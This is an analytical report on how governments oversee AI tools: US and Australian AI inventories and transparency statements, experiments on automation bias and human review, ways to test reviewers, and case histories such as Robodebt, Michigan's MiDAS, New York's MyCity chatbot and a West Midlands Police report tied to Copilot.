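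ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to run away. The other had screened job applicants' CVs for only about six months. Critics of government AI most want to see tools like these withdrawn, but ICE didn't publish its reasons, so the safeguards may have had nothing to do with it. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and that might have been a loss.

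Outsiders would know almost none of this without the forms. They could compare January with July only because the department had to publish entries in a standard format. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought other agencies could learn from Homeland Security's decision to update its list during the year. But journalists and campaigners had to make the comparison themselves, and they could do so only because they had the older version. An inventory that kept its previous entries, with a date and a reason for each change, would make comparison much easier at very little cost.

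### What counts as high-impact in hiring

Most of the department's 46 exemptions rest on the argument that the tool supports a decision without being its principal basis. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, disputes this for the surveillance towers on the southern border. The towers' software alerts agents when it detects a person, and the department says it isn't high-impact because it "merely alerts". Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. The department could answer that any arrest depends on what the officers find when they get there. The phrase "principal basis" can support either reading, and Edelman was interested in this kind of ambiguity.

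OMB presumes that AI used in employment decisions is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, advised that several common uses usually aren't, including evaluating applicants and reviewing files before a job offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasons that the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. It added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, because the official's own review has to justify the decision.

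Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but worried about tools that summarise and recommend candidates, which can strongly affect who gets a job. OPM's condition is quite demanding. If 300 people apply and a manager opens only the ten files the software ranked highest, she has not independently reviewed the other 290, so OPM's reasoning, read literally, wouldn't exempt that use.

Once an agency decides that its hiring tool isn't high-impact, it no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that might reveal how managers use it. The exemption depends on managers reviewing files carefully, but nobody has to check that they do. An agency could check by sampling a few hiring rounds each year and counting how many low-ranked files managers opened.

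The memorandum both supports and complicates Edelman's theory. Several agencies had already adopted the lenient reading before a central authority endorsed it, much as she would expect. But OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memorandum was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Those agencies had chosen the stricter reading themselves, and the central authority pressed them to relax it.

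### Australia's transparency statements

Australian federal agencies publish statements about how they use AI. The website APS AI Tracker stores successive versions of these statements and measures how much wording agencies share. Its page on the Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces workplace law, lists four of the 11 passages in that agency's statement as shared with other agencies, including the opening commitment to safe and responsible use and the declaration that the agency complies with the policy.

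Shared wording is what Meyer and Rowan would expect, but it is weak evidence for their theory. Agencies must cover the same eight topics, so some copying is natural, and it makes the statements easier to compare. The ombudsman's compliance table is more revealing. It lists 11 requirements and marks all of them "Yes", with notes beside some of the answers:

| Requirement | Compliant? | Note |
|---|---|---|
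| Name an accountable owner for each use | Yes | In progress |
| Assess the impact of uses in scope | Yes | In progress |
| Share the internal register every six months | Yes | Not shared yet, because six months have not passed |
| Train staff | Yes | About 95% by June 2026 |

The policy's duties phase in over time, so "Yes" may mean the agency is on schedule. The agency also included candid notes that it could have left out. But anyone who counted only the answers would record full compliance for an agency that was still assessing its systems.

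The ombudsman also narrowed a commitment in August 2026. It had previously said that it did not use AI where the public might interact with it directly or where it might significantly affect them. It now says that it has no such uses "without human review", so AI could play a part in a decision that significantly affects someone if a member of staff reviews it. The agency says its AI is strictly advisory and that staff make every decision about compliance and entitlements, so the narrower wording may simply be more accurate.

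The Department of Social Services gave a less favourable account of itself. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a February 2026 revision of its statement marked most requirements as "in development", with due dates running to December. By July the department had published an AI strategy and formally appointed a chief AI officer. In the same revision it removed a section that had promised performance measures for every use of AI. This fits the pattern Meyer and Rowan described, because the department added offices and documents while dropping a promise to measure results. However, AI models write the site's change logs, and its summary still lists the dropped promise as current, so the log needs checking against the statement itself.

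In September the department disclosed a new tool for the National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of child sexual abuse in institutions. The tool converts scanned and handwritten applications into machine-readable text, which staff must check against the original before they make any decision. An auditor could test this promise by looking for evidence of the check in 50 applications, but couldn't test a general commitment to responsible AI that way.

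The privacy regulator made the sharpest change. Until October 2026, its statement said that it did not use AI for any of its functions. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that the new version discloses uses including summarising documents and supporting case management. The only earlier edit since tracking began in November 2025 was cosmetic. A start date for each use would show whether the regulator adopted these tools recently or its earlier statement had been wrong for months.

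### Learning what passes

The forms described so far fail to show what agencies do. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, worries instead about approval systems that work. AI output is uncertain, so agencies that want to rely on it add thresholds, checklists and standard reasons that make decisions consistent and easy to review. As caseloads grow, an office with the same number of reviewers has to settle more cases by fixed rules.

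Consistent rules help auditors, but they also help officials learn what will pass. Suppose a new minister wants to stop paying an unpopular group of immigrants, and the office has an AI tool that checks draft rules for legal problems. The tool flags a draft that names "recent arrivals". Staff then try "claimants without five years of local records", which has nearly the same effect, and it passes. If human lawyers checked the drafts, the minister would need several people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist.

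Peterson puts this into a formal model. Let *ρ* be the chance that one draft both passes and does the intended damage, and *ψ* the chance that it survives appeals for long enough to matter. Officials can try *M* drafts at each of *N* approval points. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^(*MN*)

With invented values of *ρ* = 2% and *ψ* = 50%, a single draft succeeds 1% of the time. Ten drafts at one approval point succeed about 10% of the time, but ten drafts at each of 20 points succeed 87% of the time. Limiting officials to two drafts per point cuts that 87% to 33%, while faster appeals that halve *ψ* cut it to 63%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If the same legal obstacle blocks every draft, the chance of success is lower than calculated. If wording that works once also works elsewhere, a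 single success can do more damage.

Standard procedures also make open lawbreaking easier to detect, so their overall effect depends on which change is larger. Peterson's total risk is:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × (1 − *p*)

Here *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. Suppose an agency with no standard procedures has *F*₀ = 40% and *p* = 0. A first round of standardisation reduces *F*₀ to 10% and raises *p* to 5%, so the total risk falls from 40% to 14.5%. A second round reduces *F*₀ only to 8% but raises *p* to 10%, so the total rises to 17.2%. Peterson proves that a reversal like this can happen when each round deters less open abuse than the one before.

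One objection is that clear rules also leave fewer grey areas to exploit. Peterson accepts that the reversal disappears if those areas shrink fast enough. The paper recommends keeping the audit trail but limiting how many drafts officials can submit, separating the people who test a policy from those who put it into effect, and speeding up appeals.

Peterson has no data to support the model but uses it to predict that, after a change of government, actions that follow procedure but provoke public dispute should be more common where AI approval systems cover more work. The effect should be strongest where insiders get rapid feedback on their drafts and weaker where AI only advises.

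The United States changed government in January 2025, and its agencies have reused an argument that has been accepted. Homeland Security applied the "principal basis" reasoning to dozens of tools, and OPM then published a version for other agencies. But officials made these classifications themselves, without an AI system to test drafts against, and there is no sign that they submitted one wording after another. The Biden administration's rules also let agencies exempt uses from its presumed categories. A fair test would compare how often the same agencies exempted similar tools before and after the change of government.

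Homeland Security's new AI directive, in force since September 2026, suggests that leaders may not need to look for wording that satisfies an inconvenient rule. The chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Bowman objects that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. Peterson's argument is probably more relevant to rules that a new government can't easily change, such as statutes.

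The directive also leaves a grey area of the kind Peterson describes, because it bans "improper" large-scale monitoring of individuals. In September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people, and said it would assess the contractor's use of AI against the directive. Whether the directive would allow such monitoring depends largely on who decides what "improper" means. The privacy officer, who used to have to ensure that AI did not erode privacy protections, now has to ensure that it complies with them.

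### Signs of substantive oversight

An outsider can't see directly whether officials understand a system, but some evidence is much harder to produce without real checking.

| Subject | Formal compliance can produce | Substantive oversight should also produce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "Yes" or "in progress" | The date and result of the last test, and what staff did about it |
| A lower risk rating | A new label | A written reason, and the evidence that would reverse it |
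| A return to pilot status | The word "pilot" | Fewer users or cases, and an end date |
| Human review | A promise that staff check outputs | The number of outputs checked and the number rejected |
| Waivers | A signature | An independent reviewer and an expiry date |
| Changes to the record | The latest version | Earlier entries, with dates and reasons |

A record of faults is also a good sign. Any AI assistant that summarises 60,000 files a year will make mistakes, so an office that reports none probably isn't looking for them. But a record of faults doesn't prove that oversight is working, since an office can find many faults without fixing any.

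If OMB turned this table into new fields on the inventory form, agencies would learn to fill those in too. Auditors can make that harder by varying what they ask for and requesting the underlying evidence at short notice. At the benefits office, they could check the access log for the folder of test results and would find that nobody had opened it.

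## Can human review of each case keep errors in check?

When officials approve a tool like the case-file assistant, they usually assume that a caseworker will check each output before it affects anyone. If she does, an error rate of 3% looks tolerable, because she will catch most of the errors. Reviewing later changes to the tool also seems less urgent, since a worse model would only give her more to correct.

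### What a reviewer needs

A caseworker can catch a bad summary only if she has time to open the file and knows the rules well enough to see what matters in it. She also needs information that didn't come from the assistant, because a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter looks complete to anyone who reads nothing else. Finally, she needs the authority to disregard the summary and a manager who won't mark her down for being slower than colleagues who don't check.

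Having one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. An experienced caseworker with two minutes per file will miss the letter, and so will a new recruit who has all afternoon but doesn't know that the letter affects eligibility.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Act will require the overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. An office could appoint someone with all three and still give her only two minutes per file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide or suitable means to override a system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving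 them the power to do it. They would judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, so appointing a reviewer would not be enough by itself.

Time is probably the easiest of these conditions to lose. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, raises the possibility that rising expectations are absorbing the productivity gains from AI. If AI summaries save a caseworker 20 minutes a file, her manager may fill that time with more files, leaving none of it for checking. The survey also found that frontline workers use generative AI at least as much as other staff but know less about the rules for it.

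### The cost in staff

Suppose the benefits office wants someone to check all 60,000 summaries a year against their files, and allows ten minutes for each. That takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time posts at 1,650 working hours a year. A sixty-page file would get ten seconds a page, which is enough to notice a doctor's letter but not to read it. If every file were that long, reading them at a minute a page would take about 36 posts.

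The six posts could still be worth their cost. If 3% of summaries contain a serious error, there are 1,800 errors, and reviewers who caught half would spend about 11 hours per error caught. Officials could easily spend that long on an appeal, and the claimant may have no money in the meantime. But if a better model halved the error rate, the same reviewers would spend about 22 hours per error caught, and a manager looking for savings might cut the posts just as people had come to trust the tool.

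The office can't count on another model to tell reviewers which pages matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a test with a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could trace themes through a family's case, but they couldn't correctly pick out the case notes that were relevant to its goals, especially in complex cases. Reviewers would want the most help with those cases. Newer models may do better, but the office would have to test them on its own files.

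Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that the department no longer had the resources or contract support to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents and network security, and didn't mention decisions about food benefits. He would give agents minimal privileges, and let them run without a person only where the agency had analysed its networks and had a very good framework for managing risk. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

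Rojas was at least open about it. If the benefits office lost three of its six reviewers and still required the remaining three to check every file, they would have five minutes for each file, and the paperwork would look the same as before.

### What experiments show

Green (2021) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she never looks for a medical letter because the summary doesn't mention one, and an error of commission if she reads the letter but still accepts a summary that contradicts it.

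The experiment most similar to benefits-office work took place in Los Angeles in 2025. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits. Thirty-one caseworkers worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers planted wrong suggestions so that each person's chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate.

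The suggestions helped a great deal on average. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right, and those with a nearly perfect chatbot got 76%. Even chatbots that were right only 53–73% of the time raised the score to 57%. To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that sometimes came with one:

| | Worked alone | Saw a correct suggestion | Saw a wrong suggestion |
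|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 questions | 38% right | 73% right | 19% right |
| The four easy questions | 75% right | 85% right | 30% right |

On the easy questions, many caseworkers who would have answered correctly gave up the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The figures imply that a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time on easy questions to do more good than harm, but only 36% of the time across all 35 questions. The 81% is a rough estimate because it is based on four questions. The real chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a smaller set that it had to answer in its own words.

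The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of suggestions however accurate the chatbot was, so those with an excellent chatbot also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, when copying its answers would have given them 100%.

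The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which left them without the independent information a reviewer needs. They might have caught more errors with the policy manual open. The caseworkers also help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims themselves. In addition, 37% of them failed a demanding attention check, though tired staff in a real office might fail it too.

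In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied officials who decide claims. Eight adjudicators of unemployment benefits in Colorado produced 788 drafts of follow-up questions for claimants and employers in old cases, using an AI tool in some weeks and not in others. Six quality assurance staff and managers then compared the drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

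All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per case, and the quality staff had no clear preference for drafts written with it. On complex cases, the adjudicators spent the saved time editing. Two said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and those two adjudicators' drafts improved. The tool used a small model that could run on the state's own secure system, so a stronger model might have helped more.

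Reviewers can also add bias of their own. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment they ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group had no AI, another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

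Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They didn't always follow either, and chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, but the AI still affected their choices. Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI didn't remove bias about nationality, because participants partly overrode it to suit their own preferences.

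In later interviews, thirteen participants said they wanted to know whether their past decisions had been right and when they should override the AI. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. So if a benefits office praises speed, its caseworkers probably won't defend slow checking.

### Why the results differ

Some researchers have found no automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, regardless of its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants didn't find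 this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

The findings conflict partly because the studies defined the problem differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a person. Gosciak and colleagues compared bad advice with no advice, so a wrong hint from a colleague might have been as harmful as one from the chatbot in their study. Whether a caseworker trusts software in particular or advice in general makes no difference to the claimant.

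People's own opinions also affect whether they follow a system's advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that Dutch police officers followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust. An officer with a firm view can correct a faulty system, but can also overrule a correct one. The Los Angeles caseworkers were often unsure, so they had weaker views of their own to weigh against the chatbot's answers. Uncertainty can't fully explain their behavior, since they also gave up correct answers to easy questions. A chatbot's fluent sentences may persuade people better than a grade or a score.

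The choice of comparison can also change a result. In Colorado, the quality staff preferred drafts from the model alone to the questions the agency had actually sent, by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred drafts written without AI by the trial's adjudicators to the questions the agency had sent, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching and there was no backlog. An office that compared its new tool only with old records would have credited the software with an improvement that the trial's adjudicators also achieved without it.

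Almost all of these experiments used artificial tasks and lasted a few hours or weeks, a weakness of the whole field according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The experiments are good evidence that people struggle to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but weaker evidence of how often a caseworker who uses the same assistant every day for two years will miss an error, because she could become more skilled or more complacent over that time.

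### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can leave the public worse protected, because they make it easier to adopt faulty tools. He observes that governments allow risky tools on condition that a person oversees them. Of the 41 policy documents he collected, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An office can satisfy the first group by having someone click "approve". This part of the argument is slightly dated, since the US policy now also requires testing and monitoring for high-impact AI. But the rules still rely heavily on human review. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision at Level III.

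His next premise is that people can't do this review reliably. He cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without removing it, and that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Police in London judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly when they did.

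Someone could accept all this and still want a reviewer, because a person who catches half the errors is useful even if unreliable. Green also mentions an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. His evidence mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, which a judge can't look up. A caseworker checking a summary can look up whether the file contains a doctor's letter. The premise is therefore stronger for the benefits office's fraud model than for its summaries, as long as the caseworker has time to look.

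Green argues that the promise of review gives officials and the public false confidence and shifts blame from leaders to frontline staff. Wisconsin's supreme court had doubts about a risk score called COMPAS, but let judges use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet he and other leaders had chosen a system that he himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

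These cases show that officials use human review as a defence, but not how many tools governments would have rejected without it. Some agencies might have dropped the tool, and others might have run it with no reviewer. Finding out would require a comparison of similar agencies under different rules, which Green doesn't offer.

He wants an agency to justify in writing why a tool suits the decision, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that offices should remove the reviewer. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes a milder proposal, that human oversight can work and EU law should require tests of it. The practical objection to both is the time that testing takes. Colorado's trial took weeks of work from adjudicators and quality staff who also had a backlog to clear, and a supplier can replace a model before such a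 trial is over.

Green's last point would hold even if reviewers made no mistakes, because a person who checks single cases can't fix a tool whose purpose is wrong. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, similarly argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees the effects of design choices that other people made earlier. In the benefits office, a caseworker could decide every claim in the slow queue correctly and never learn that the sorting had made those claimants wait two months.

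### Why override rates mislead

Managers often judge review by the *override rate*, the share of outputs that staff reject or change. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it. If *e* is the share of outputs with an error, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject, then:

*override rate* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

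Here are three invented offices that each review 1,000 summaries:

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Good summaries rejected | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful staff | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Bad system, inattentive staff | 80 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% | 72 |
| Average system, suspicious staff | 30 | 18 | 97 | 11.5% | 12 |

The first two offices would report almost the same rate, although one leaves 72 times as many errors uncorrected as the other. Most overrides by the suspicious staff in the third office are mistakes, yet those staff would look the most diligent.

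Green notes that European and British data protection guidance treats very frequent agreement between staff and a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. The warning is reasonable, but if staff have to show a minimum number of overrides, they will find something to reject. An office learns more by looking at which outputs staff override than by counting overrides. For example, if caseworkers set aside favourable summaries far more often for one ethnic group, a manager should find out why.

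### How to test reviewers

To measure the staff's attention separately from the system's quality, an office has to know where some of the errors are. It can plant errors by having a tester take old files whose correct outcome is known, alter some of the summaries and mix the files into the normal work. Some altered summaries should omit a document and others should misstate one, because a reviewer may be good at finding only one kind of error. The tester should also include summaries known to be correct, to count how often reviewers reject good work. No altered summary may be used in a live claim.

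Measuring how well reviewers catch errors would take too long using natural errors alone. If 3% of files contain errors, a caseworker who reviews 200 files will see about six, and nobody will know which files they are. Even with deliberately planted errors, the sample for one person is small. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If ten similar reviewers together catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53–67%. The office can therefore learn how well its review works as a whole long before it can fairly rank individuals.

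Staff should know that tests happen, but not which files are tests. If managers punish caseworkers for missing errors, caseworkers will protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. A test with too many errors can also overstate how well the office catches them, since people who find a mistake in every fifth summary will probably start reading more carefully than usual.

Asking reviewers how well they check doesn't reliably show whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Many ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

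In a blind second decision, another caseworker decides the claim from the original file, without seeing the summary or the first decision. This tests the outcome as well as the summary. Some disagreement is normal, so the office also needs pairs of caseworkers who both work without the assistant. If those pairs disagree on 12% of claims, and pairs in which one person used the assistant disagree on 15%, only the extra three points could be due to the assistant. An experienced colleague then has to work out which decision was right. At an hour per file, 300 second decisions take 300 hours, compared with 10,000 to check every file, but they protect only the claimants in the sample.

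Time per case is the easiest check, because the case-management system probably records it already. If a caseworker approves a sixty-page file 40 seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that she reviewed it properly. In Los Angeles, caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with the chatbot and 38 without it, and still followed its mistakes. Staff who know they are being timed can also leave a file open without reading it.

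### When reviewers miss too much

An office whose reviewers fail these tests can change how they review cases. Green thinks a promising approach is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. A caseworker might skim the file and list the documents that matter, then open the summary and compare it with her list. This gives her information that doesn't depend on the summary, but it takes up some of the time the summary saves.

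Making checks easier should also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The Home Office left references to the source pages out of its pilot summaries. Including them would reduce that effort, though they can't help a caseworker find a letter the summary omits.

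The office would need to repeat the planted-error test after any such change, because measuring only speed and confidence can make a change look successful when accuracy has not improved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display to help people check an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

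## How long have faults gone unseen, and what revealed them?

In five well-documented cases from Australia, the United States and Britain, faults that an agency's tests and reviewers had missed went unseen for between 11 weeks and about a year and a half before someone else found them. In two of these cases, the faulty system kept running for almost two years or longer after that.

Some of the faults were there from the first day, and others appeared later. Monitoring for change can miss the original faults because it compares a system with its own past. For example, it wouldn't detect a benefits calculator that has always used the wrong formula, because the results would be consistent with last year's.

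### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with the tax office's annual figures. It often spread the annual figure evenly across the year and sent a debt notice if the result was higher than the person's reports. An expert who advised the later inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this averaging effectively assumed stable earnings all year. Many people on benefits, especially students and people without standard full-time hours, have earnings that vary.

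Suppose a hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a bill for A$2,275, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, so someone might need payslips more than five years old to disprove a debt.

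The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to call witnesses, found that the scheme had already drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled against income averaging, and similar rulings followed. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier and made them public.

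The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry also heard officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Several oversight bodies examined the scheme while it was running, but it continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission later criticised two of these bodies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the privacy regulator, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

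It took litigation to end Australia's robodebt scheme. In November 2019 the government said it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

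In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and reduced to zero the debts based on averaging. A further settlement, approved in June 2026, brought the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to make compensation for about 125,000 people tax-free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The inquiry had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its report on them, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026.

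### MiDAS

Michigan had made almost the same mistake two years earlier. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decides whether unemployed people qualify for benefits and whether they have committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding without a staff member making the decision.

MiDAS spread a claimant's wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose someone earns $800 a week for six weeks, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefits for the remaining seven. Averaging records her as earning $369 in every week of the quarter, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method.

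Michigan's unemployment insurance system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggests a much lower error rate. Staff had re-examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. The 93% applies to determinations the computer made, according to the Associated Press (2017), so a different mix of cases may explain the gap.

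Averaged wages had led to the original finding in 72% of those 6,872 reversals. But a reversal doesn't prove the claimant was honest, because the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied wages week by week, and employers often didn't cooperate.

Michigan's state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In April the auditor added that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time. This kept the number of appeals down, which made the system look better than it was. By then, local television journalists had been reporting for about a year on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged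 shortcomings* (2016)).

MiDAS had a different problem after Congress created emergency unemployment benefits for the pandemic in 2020, because nobody programmed it to handle fraud issues unique to those benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that if a claimant submitted false documents to qualify for the new benefits, it couldn't use MiDAS to make a fraud finding or impose the penalty. In a December 2023 press release, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, the agency said it would replace the system.

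### MyCity

New York City launched a chatbot for small business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together online. On 29 March 2024, about five months later, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. Their journalists discovered this by asking it questions.

The city had assumed it could fix problems while the public used the chatbot. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a recording in which a man who had discussed the project with a city commissioner's team praised their attitude, saying they worked through concerns without letting them slow things down. He also told listeners to "expect some bumps". The fault was probably there at launch, since a language model can be wrong from its first answer, but the journalists' tests can't show when any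 particular error began.

The chatbot kept giving bad answers to readers who tried it after the first story. The city left it online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and said the tool needed real-world experience to improve. The site began to warn visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). This left shopkeepers to check the answers themselves, though they were presumably asking because they didn't know the law.

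In January 2026, 22 months after the first story, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut down the chatbot. He said it had cost about half a million dollars. The city had not yet set a date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the wider MyCity project poorly and spent $100 million on it. The number of businesses that followed the chatbot's bad advice is unknown.

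### West Midlands Police

On 16 October 2025 a local safety advisory group told the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for their match in Birmingham on 6 November. This was the option the police preferred. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for written evidence so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October. The police report cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

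The most careful account is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary. One interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Summaries such as the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) attribute the ban to false output from Copilot. Cooke's dates don't support this, because the safety advisory group had advised the ban eight days before the report, and the police briefings it heard beforehand didn't mention the match. But he thinks the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend a ban.

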